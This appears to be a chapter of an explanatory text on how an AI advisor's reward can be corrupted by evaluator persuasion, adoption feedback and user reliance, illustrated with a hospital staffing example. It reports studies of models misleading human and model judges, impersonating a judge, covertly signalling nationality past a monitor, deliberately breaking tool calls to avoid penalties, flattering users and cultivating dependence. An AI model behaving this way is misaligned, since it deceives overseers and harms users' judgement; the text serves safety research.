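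One advantage of a built-in limit over testing is that it caps the evaluator's leakage. By showing her the same plan with different messages, the hospital can prove only that her leakage is at least a certain size, because a cleverer message might move her further.

### How easily people are misled

The best-known evidence of evaluators being misled comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and developers then train a language model to get high scores from it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The programming model's reward stood in for human ratings and depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. Thirty-five evaluators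 had the story in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve the models' work more often. With a reward model built for the story task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to write less readable code that passed the tests the student evaluators thought of.

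Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and that the reward model received no story. They retested one of the two story settings with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

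So the 2024 figures probably exaggerate how much ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence of what happens when whatever gives the reward can't check the answer and can reward only plausibility. This is a bug in a training pipeline, but an evaluator faces the same problem whenever she judges a staffing plan that no hospital has tried.

Models can mislead people even without this kind of training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking an online quiz for a reward chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with an incentive to succeed. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, whether it argued for right answers, which raised the quiz takers' accuracy, or for wrong ones, which lowered it. Its persuasiveness waned over repeated interactions. This is mildly reassuring for an evaluator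 who reads many plans, but further training could teach an advisor new ways to persuade her.

### Plausible explanations and model judges

Training can require more judgements than people have time to make, so developers often use models as evaluators. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 of them on wrong solutions to maths problems and found that persuasive language frequently raised the scores. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but still gave scores up to 4.2% higher.

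*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that stripping the rhetoric out of a plan before the evaluator sees it would be enough to solve this. The researchers asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. They kept the image and the answer the same and changed only the accompanying explanation.

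| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain explanations misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical the text sounded did not correlate with how far it misled them. Threats lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points, and packing in information lowered it by 14.4. Even when the judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once it came with a plausible one, compared with 10% when it came with empty filler text.

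Removing the rhetoric but keeping the reasons would therefore leave most of the problem. Removing the whole explanation would have harmed these judges' decisions little on average, because explanations made them more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike and didn't clearly help them tell the two apart. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did reject more wrong answers when they saw explanations. An evaluator of plans might lose more without explanations, since they can show her the value of an unfamiliar idea.

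Telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, compared with explanations alone, and having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The effects varied by model, and the conservative instruction made one model slightly worse.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that separation worked better than a warning. Six frontier models attempted 24 tasks, which involved finding a safe download, spotting the best deal among online listings and choosing a secure code change. Another model, GPT-5, had the right solution and sent them advice. Without advice, the models succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time on average. Malicious advice cut their success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and good advice raised it by 19.9.

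The models could still tell good advice from bad when asked directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, they valued the actions recommended by the malicious advisor at −0.47 on average, and those recommended by the helpful one at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues used this ability to build a safeguard that keeps the advisor's words away from the judgement:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action.
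2. Another estimates the value of that action without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses an action as though there had been no advice.
4. A formula uses the estimated value to update its trust in the advisor, then follows either the advice or the model's own choice.

Under malicious advice, the safeguard recovered 36.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. Under good advice, the safeguard lost 17.2 points and the warning lost 15.6. The formula shows why the safeguard loses points when the advice is good. If trust starts at 0.5, the model's own reliability is 0.7, and the model values the recommended action at 0.5, trust rises only to about 0.56, so the model keeps its own choice.

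These models were acting as principals, but an evaluator could use the same method. Someone other than the advisor would reduce plan A to a list of its shift changes, and the evaluator would score the list without seeing the advisor's argument for it.

### Giving the evaluator a critic

The hospital could answer the advisor's argument instead of hiding it. Studies with human judges suggest that hearing both sides is better than hearing one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI consultant.

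Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant had no significant effect. Combining several judges' verdicts by weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, though about a third of the answers were still wrong. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

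Debaters can exploit a judge's biases too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give undue weight to whatever comes first. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any one tactic.

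The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one model judge, so 8.6 points doesn't describe a typical debate. It may be closer to what a trained advisor would achieve, since training also selects for whatever works. The figure is also a rough measure of leakage. At 0.086, it is more than twice the limit in the worked example, though a larger margin could make up for it.

A critic's value to a model judge depends on both the critic and how the judge uses the criticism. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more right ones. In the other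 two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and having a critic led the judge to check the solution less often. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

All of this evidence comes from models that hadn't trained against their judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge and its votes as the reward. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its answers. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

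The researchers then trained the same model as a critic too, rewarding it with whatever share of the votes the solver failed to win. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver stopped impersonating it. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain at the peak is modest, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters for staffing plans because without true answers the hospital wouldn't know when to stop training.

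The critic had to be trained alongside the solver, because frozen critics worked no better than no critic. Two simpler ideas also failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, and making the solver number its steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Critics can also sway the evaluator. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every case. They restored the balance by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit set between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. With an even weaker judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply helped keep that judge accurate, though the solver wrote in capital letters and made accusations of its own.

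In mathematics and programming, a capable judge can check a critic's claim by working through the step or running the code. The hospital's evaluator could also check a critic's claim that plan A leaves one nurse on a ward on Sunday nights, but she would have more trouble checking a claim that the plan will damage morale. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when a question has no objectively correct answer.

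## How the results of adopted plans get back into training

An evaluator who can't tell in advance whether plan A will damage morale has good reason to look up what happened after earlier plans. But the hospital only has results for the plans its managers adopted. Once those results influence her scores, adoption influences the advisor's reward again, even though the reward formula still doesn't include it.

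### Approval that depends on the outcome

Under MONA, the evaluator approves or marks down each step before anyone sees its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without that restriction, using their simulated loan applications. A Gemini model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model could therefore get a perfect score by conveying nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect.

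Ordinary training taught the model to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, which meant the loan should be approved, the model said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it called her English, the model warned that she had very little disposable income. Under MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

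The researchers then changed where the approval came from. A frozen model read each rewritten application and decided on the loan, and the rewrite's approval was based on the quality of that decision. Training still optimized only one step ahead, and the model being trained no longer made the final decision. It still learned to slant its rewrites, because doing so influenced the frozen model's decisions.

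The hospital's managers correspond to the frozen model. Suppose a share *w* of the evaluator's score comes from the result the hospital gets, and the rest from her own estimate of the plan's worth. With an honest message, plan A earns 10 − 7*w* on average and plan B earns 4 − 0.4*w*, so the advisor keeps proposing A until *w* passes 91%. But leaving out the risk of a dispute raises A's adoption from 30% to 60%, which adds 3*w* to the reward, so the omission is rewarded whenever *w* is above zero. Developers who checked only which plans the advisor proposed would not notice it.

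To block this route, the evaluator must score the plan before she or anyone advising her sees its results. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this rules out several existing methods for automatically scoring intermediate steps.

The results are less clear when a model learns to give approval from examples of earlier behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the game in which an agent can block a camera and push in two boxes. In the data released with the original experiments, agents with ordinary training used the trick in 91.5% of episodes and did the job as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with two small classifiers trained on samples of play. One estimated the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of the trick, and the difference between the two estimates served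 as the approval.

The trick didn't come back under any version of learned approval that Heath tried. But in the best run the agent did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It more strongly suggests that an evaluator can be too poor to teach the agent either the job or the trick.

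### Slick plans and plain plans

Suppose the hospital never lets a plan's results affect that plan's own score. Its evaluator is a model that the hospital retrains once a year on the records of past plans. Some of those plans were slick, with confident summaries and attractive charts, and others were plain. Both kinds are worth 5 on average when the managers carry them out. The managers adopt 80% of the slick plans and 20% of the plain ones, and a clerk enters a zero for every plan they turn down.

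| | Slick plans | Plain plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average worth if carried out | 5 | 5 |
| Adoption rate | 80% | 20% |
| Average in the records | **4** | **1** |
| Average over adopted plans only | 5 | 5 |

The evaluator learns to score slick plans 4 and plain plans 1. It then scores each new plan before the managers see it, so the advisor's pay appears independent of their decision. But a plan's score is now its worth multiplied by the adoption rate of plans like it, so the advisor is in effect receiving results pay with a delay of up to a year. If plain plans were worth 10 on average, they would still earn only 2.

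The feedback can also get stronger. If the managers see the scores, they may adopt 90% of the slick plans and 10% of the plain ones the following year. The records would then show 4.5 for the slick plans and 0.5 for the plain ones.

Medical researchers do something very similar with real data. Many models that estimate a patient's risk learn from test results, and their developers often record untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that if doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, a model can learn to underestimate that group's risk. Doctors who act on its estimates will then go on testing the group too little. Developers have a reason to fill in the missing results, because a model trained only on tested patients may be reliable only for the small fraction of people whom doctors test.

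Unequal testing doesn't always distort the model's performance. Chang and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risk for any given characteristics, the model does equally well on both because it can't distinguish them. This exception doesn't apply to the hospital, because an evaluator can easily tell a slick plan from a plain one.

### Repairing the records

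The hospital faces the same problem of selective labels as a court deciding on bail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses it as

*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

where *Y*\* is the true outcome, *Z* is 1 if the decision-maker selected the case and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is what the records show. For a rejected plan, *Y* is zero however good the plan was.

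Leaving out rejected plans works in the slick-plan example, where both averages come out at 5, but only because the managers' choices within each kind of plan had nothing to do with how good the plans were. Suppose instead that half the plans of each kind are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. The managers adopt all the good slick plans and 60% of the worthless ones. They read plain plans more sceptically, and adopt 40% of the good ones and none of the worthless ones. The adoption rates are still 80% and 20%, but the adopted slick plans now average 6.25 and the adopted plain plans average 10. An evaluator trained on these records would rate plain plans higher and so reward the advisor for writing them, even though both kinds are equally good on average.

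Without further assumptions, the hospital can work out only a range for each kind of plan's true average. If every plan is worth between 0 and 10, and the adopted plans of each kind average 5, the true average is between 4 and 6 for slick plans and between 1 and 9 for plain ones. By entering zeros, the clerk in effect chose the bottom of each range.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* makes two assumptions to get exact answers instead of ranges. Among cases that look alike in the data, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. If both hold, the hospital can weight each adopted plan by one over its chance of adoption, as a principal can when choosing plans at random.

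Researchers have several suggestions for when the assumptions fail:

- **Compare decision-makers.** When decisions rest on reasons that nobody recorded, reweighting can't remove the bias. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) draws on the records of several decision-makers instead. If similar plans go to an easy-going hospital and a strict one, the plans that only the easy-going one adopts give some idea of what the strict one is missing.
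- **Estimate the missing outcomes.** *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) deals with the untested patients whom researchers have recorded as healthy. It fills in estimated outcomes for them, refits the model and repeats. The estimates are only as good as the model's picture of people nobody tested.
- **Use agreement among experts.** De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. If experts never select some kind of case, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) adds, any conclusion about it rests on strong assumptions. Both propose learning from the experts' decisions where the experts are consistent.

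Using expert agreement as evidence makes sense for a patient whom every doctor would send home. It would be a poor choice for the hospital, because the managers consistently dislike plans that upset old routines, and their dislike would give plan A a low score.

A better fix is to pilot a random sample of rejected plans, which would supply some of the missing results. The hospital should at least log every plan it rejects, with the result marked "unknown" and the managers' reason for refusing. The reasons help because the records are so hard to correct without them.

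Blank entries also cause a problem if the advisor can influence which entries are blank. Cursor had this problem with its coding agent, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The hospital can't likewise count rejected plans as failures, because that would reward the advisor for slickness again.

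### Ratings from people who took the advice

Adoption affects training more directly through user ratings. People who like a suggestion and act on it are likely to rate it highly, and people who reject it may well rate it poorly.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many reward signals in training, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

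The rating signal was one of many factors, and OpenAI doesn't blame it for the whole problem. But even a small reward for pleasing people can give an advisor rewarded for the quality of its plans a reason to leave out an awkward risk.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that pleases people at first and disappoints them later. But long-term satisfaction still measures how people feel about the advice they took, so the hospital's managers could be content with plan B for years if they had never heard of plan A.

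In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole path from advice to rating. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the conversations that simulated users had rated especially high or low. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and far more users went ahead.

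Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, since most people don't reward a chatbot for getting them to smoke. But in another of their experiments, where only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them. It behaved properly with almost everybody else, so a check of typical conversations would probably have missed the problem.

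Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler ways to manipulate users. Adding safety training reduced the behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

It is safer to keep ratings out of the reward and treat bad ones as a reason to investigate. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But developers can still look at the ratings when they decide which version to release, and that decision is part of training too.

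### Choosing the version that people use most

Suppose the hospital's developers train 20 versions of the advisor on the evaluator's score alone. All 20 propose plan A, but by chance they word it differently, so its adoption rate varies around 30% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developers try all 20 and keep the one with the highest adoption rate. On average, the version they keep gets plan A adopted about 39% of the time. If they repeat this with 20 new variations on the version kept from the previous round, and the spread stays the same, the rate reaches about 77% after five rounds, even though no training update rewarded adoption. The same can happen with a single model if the developers keep rewriting its instructions and choose between them by usage.

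*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this effect in systems that can change the data they later receive. A news service, for example, can predict clicks more accurately either by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. An incentive is "hidden" if the learner doesn't respond to it, and a change to the training method can make the learner start responding.

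In one of their tests, an agent chose in every round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round by 0.5 and raised its reward in the next round by 1, so always cooperating earned 0.5 more per round than never cooperating. The researchers trained the agent only on the current round's reward, so it should have learned not to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never cooperated.

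They then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They ranked agents by their reward in the latest round. An agent that had cooperated in the round before received an extra 1 in reward, so it was less likely to be replaced. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own training was as short-sighted as before.

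Short-sighted training can also fail without any selection. In three of five runs, agents trained with the Q-learning algorithm kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. These agents usually repeated their last action, so they tended to be cooperating again when they received the reward for cooperating a round earlier, and the algorithm wrongly credited that reward to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news service. Selection made the system accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster and by more. The extra change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate, so tests on a weak advisor might not reveal what selection would do to a better one.

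As a remedy, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service. The hospital could likewise rotate versions of its advisor between wards, so that no version benefits from the trust it has built up. That wouldn't help if the developers were choosing versions by whether their plans were adopted, because a slanted message gets its plan adopted straight away.

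Companies do choose language models by how people respond to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions, narrowed them down to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations.

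OpenAI also says that good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts, and that this was the wrong decision. The flattery may have come from the ratings used in training, but selection then favoured a version that had it. Withdrawing HH didn't entirely solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered the March version that replaced it too sycophantic.

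*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how selection inflated rankings at Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by people's votes. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the one that scored best. In a simulation, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a better one this way. Part of such a gain is luck, and any real difference between the variants' scores reflects how much voters like them.

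The strictest safeguard is consequence invariance, which means the downstream effects of a model's outputs never influence its training. Bengio and colleagues extend this rule to choosing between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Developers may compare checkpoints on fixed data but not on errors measured after release.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 10, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. Their safety argument depends on *C* being small, and choosing versions by their effects in the world could make *C* large.

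Few developers would agree to ignore everything that happens after release. A reasonable compromise is to choose between versions using fixed tests, and to use results after release only to withdraw a version that does serious harm. Withdrawal is still selection, but it can favour persuasive versions much less than ranking 20 versions by usage can.

### The next questions and the next textbook

Adoption also changes what people ask, since managers who have adopted plan B will have questions about plan B. If the developers build the next training set from the hospital's real questions, the advisor will get plenty of practice with popular plans and very little with plan A, even if the evaluator scores every answer fairly.

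The choice of plan can also distort a comparison between versions of the advisor, because it determines which follow-up questions each version gets. Suppose the advisor averages 8 on follow-up questions about plan B and 5 on the harder ones about plan A. A version that steers the managers to B will then average higher on follow-up questions, even though the developers never look at adoption. They can prevent this by giving every version the same set of questions.

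In the simulated news service, typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps because the others had left. The questions real users ask also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used 81 models and 4.68 million training prompts to study how what people ask varies over time, between places and between groups of users. It doesn't establish that the models' advice causes any of that change.

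The slowest route is through the documents people write about plans. A hospital that adopts a plan may produce progress reports, a press release and perhaps a conference talk, while a plan it rejects leaves only a line in the minutes. Language models are trained on such documents, so the problem of selective labels recurs, and the next advisor or evaluator may be trained on a lot of text about adopted plans and almost none about rejected ones.

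Consequence invariance doesn't close this route completely. Bengio and colleagues keep the results of a model's predictions out of the current training run but allow them into a larger dataset for a later one. They rightly argue that the current model gains nothing by influencing that later dataset, because its own training data is already fixed. But the later dataset can still be biased toward advice that spreads, because such advice leaves more writing behind, whether or not any model was trying to spread it.

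Their design would also record a hospital's success story as the hospital's claim, so the model needn't take it as fact. This helps against boasting, but the training data would still lack reports about rejected plans, because nobody wrote them. Developers could train the evaluator only on documents from before the advisor's release, but it would slowly go out of date. They could also label documents written by people who followed the advice, though this gets harder as more people use the advisor without mentioning it.

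The evidence is strongest for user ratings and weakest for later writing:

| Route | Evidence that it occurs | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Results inform the approval of a plan | The trick returned in the loan experiment when a frozen model's decisions supplied the approval | Score every plan before anyone sees its results |
| The evaluator retrains on adopted plans | Medical models learn from records that count untested patients as healthy | Freeze the evaluator, or log rejected plans as unknown and pilot a random sample |
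| User ratings enter the reward | GPT-4o's April 2025 update; experiments with simulated users | Keep ratings out of the reward and investigate the bad ones |
| Developers choose versions by use | The selection of HH; population-based training in simple simulations | Choose on fixed tests, and use field results only to withdraw harmful versions |
| Adoption changes later questions | A simulated news service; real prompts also change, for uncertain reasons | Train and compare versions on a fixed set of questions |
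| People write about the plans they adopted | Mostly inference from how developers collect text | Train the evaluator on documents from before the advisor's release |

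## Advice over many rounds and growing reliance

Even if the hospital closes all these routes, the advisor can still gain from influencing people when its reward adds up over many rounds of advice.

Suppose the advisor submits one plan a month, and training pushes it to increase its total score for the year. An honest plan scores 10 every month, for a total of 120. In January the advisor could instead submit a plan that flatters the evaluator's pet theories. That plan scores only 9, but it inclines her to give every later plan an extra half point, so the total is 9 + 11 × 10.5 = 124.5. This total doesn't depend on whether the managers adopt the plans, so making the advisor's reward independent of adoption doesn't remove the gain. The advisor could also raise its total by steering people towards questions that are easy to answer well, or by making them so dependent on it that they stop looking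 for faults.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an extreme example in which a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first attempt at −100, but once the system has changed him, he rates further attempts at 100. If the system adds up the ratings as Bob gives them, its best policy is to influence him whenever the interaction lasts more than two rounds.

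### Counting one episode at a time

Reward is episodic if it adds up only within one episode, so later events can't change what the advisor earned in it. Optimization is myopic if it counts only the reward for the current step or the next few. An advisor with episodic reward may still gain by planning across the 20 messages of one session, but a fully myopic one gains nothing by planning even one message ahead. If each month is a separate episode, the hospital's advisor loses 1 point in January with the flattering plan and gains nothing from it later.

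Most ways of separating pay from adoption need a limit of this kind. The counterfactual oracle's episode ends before anyone reads its answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call episodic reward crucial for their short-answer oracle too. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent built around this limit. The agent works with an operator in a closed room and can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all its reward, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

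A short episode doesn't prevent flattery that is rewarded immediately, just as MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks. Training a model on immediate results can also produce far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

Making each training update short-sighted is also not enough. Krueger and colleagues trained agents this way, and the agents often learned to invest in later rewards when an outer loop repeatedly copied the best performers. Retraining an advisor or choosing between versions of it can have the same effect, even if its own reward covers only one session.

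### A model of growing reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out when an advisor gains by making someone depend on it. Write ρ for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the message recommends with probability ρ, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance in the next round is

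ρ′ = (1 − δ)ρ + η(1 − ρ)

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds it. The factor 1 − ρ means that there is less reliance left to gain as people get closer to following everything.

In each round, the advisor can either answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or cultivate reliance with a message that is more engaging but slightly less useful. Its reward is approval, the user's own rating of the message. Cultivating reliance lowers approval by *c* in the current round. But a user who already defers to the advisor questions it less and rates the same answer higher, which adds a bonus of αρ to each round's approval.

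The advisor's reward is the user's rating of its message, whether or not the user follows the advice. The advisor still encourages users to rely on it, because reliant users give better ratings. An advisor rewarded for judged quality can therefore still gain by making people dependent.

Let γ be the discount, the weight the advisor gives to a reward one round later. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message adds η to ρ. This is worth αηγ in the next round, αηγ²(1 − δ) in the one after, and so on. The sum is greater than *c* exactly when

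γ > *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

An advisor below this patience threshold does best by always answering. If reliance never fades, a more patient advisor does best by cultivating reliance at the start, then stopping once the remaining gain is smaller than the loss from doing so.

Oberman's example sets α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. The advisor's discount factor is 0.95, which is above the threshold, so it is patient enough to cultivate if the relationship lasts. In a session of *n* rounds, a cultivating message in the first round raises approval in the remaining *n* − 1 rounds, for a total gain of 0.19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹). The last two columns below follow from the same equations.

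| Rounds in the session | Gain from cultivating in round 1 (cost 0.1) | Rounds in which it pays to cultivate | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.097 | **0** | 0% |
| 16 | 0.102 | **1** | 1% |
| 30 | 0.147 | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

The best policy therefore never cultivates in 15 rounds but does in 16. Reliance reaches only 1% in 16 rounds, so the harm is small, but it grows in longer relationships. In the example, the person would always choose a hard but valuable task if left alone, and both of the advisor's options recommend an easy, worthless one. At 47% reliance, the person therefore loses 47% of the value in each round.

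The figure of 15 depends on invented numbers, so it isn't a recommended session length. Each round is one message, so an afternoon of planning between the hospital's managers and their advisor could easily run past 16 rounds.

The bonus α matters most for the design of pay. If it is zero and reliance doesn't fade, the threshold is 1, so no advisor that discounts the future at all gains by cultivating reliance. A rain gauge has an α of zero, because its readings don't rise as the farmer becomes more reliant. A separate evaluator also helps, unless she reads the same advisor's plans every month and gradually stops checking them.

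### What the safeguards recover

One of the three safeguards Oberman examines is a certificate at launch. The hospital might check that its managers follow only 5% of the advice, and that no single message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes the second check by definition. Reliance can meanwhile grow far beyond 5%, and Oberman proves that for any limit on the loss short of total, some advisor is patient enough to exceed it. A certified advisor need not do great harm, but the certificate can't rule it out, because it measures reliance at launch and the conversation then changes that reliance.

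An outside cap holds ρ below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. For instance, the hospital could require its managers to make most shift decisions without the advisor. If the cap is *k*, the value that a person can still secure for themselves, whatever the advisor says, falls by at most *k*/(1 − γ)². With a discount of 0.95 and at most 1 unit of value per round, all future rounds together are worth at most 20, while the limit is 400*k*. So a cap of 2% guarantees that the person loses no more than 8 of the 20, but a cap of 5% or more guarantees nothing. (The limit covers the worst case. In the example with the two tasks, a 2% cap costs only 2% of the value.)

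The advisor still has an incentive to cultivate reliance if there is room below the cap, and the cap doesn't reverse what has already happened. Oberman imagines a good situation, a bad situation that nobody can leave, and an advisor that always pushes a person towards the bad one. If the person follows 5% of the advice, there is about a 90% chance that they are stuck in the bad situation after 45 rounds.

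The last safeguard is a reset, which returns reliance to a low level after a fixed number of rounds. If it returns reliance to zero every 15 rounds, the advisor in the example never gains by cultivating reliance. This removes the incentive but doesn't limit reliance, so someone who begins each session already following 60% of the advice is no less reliant than before. Resets also don't undo past steering.

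Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting the advisor's memory may not remove the person's reliance on it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants' willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and they also came to feel closer to it. This happened even in the group whose chatbot had no memory of earlier days, and adding memory didn't significantly speed it up.

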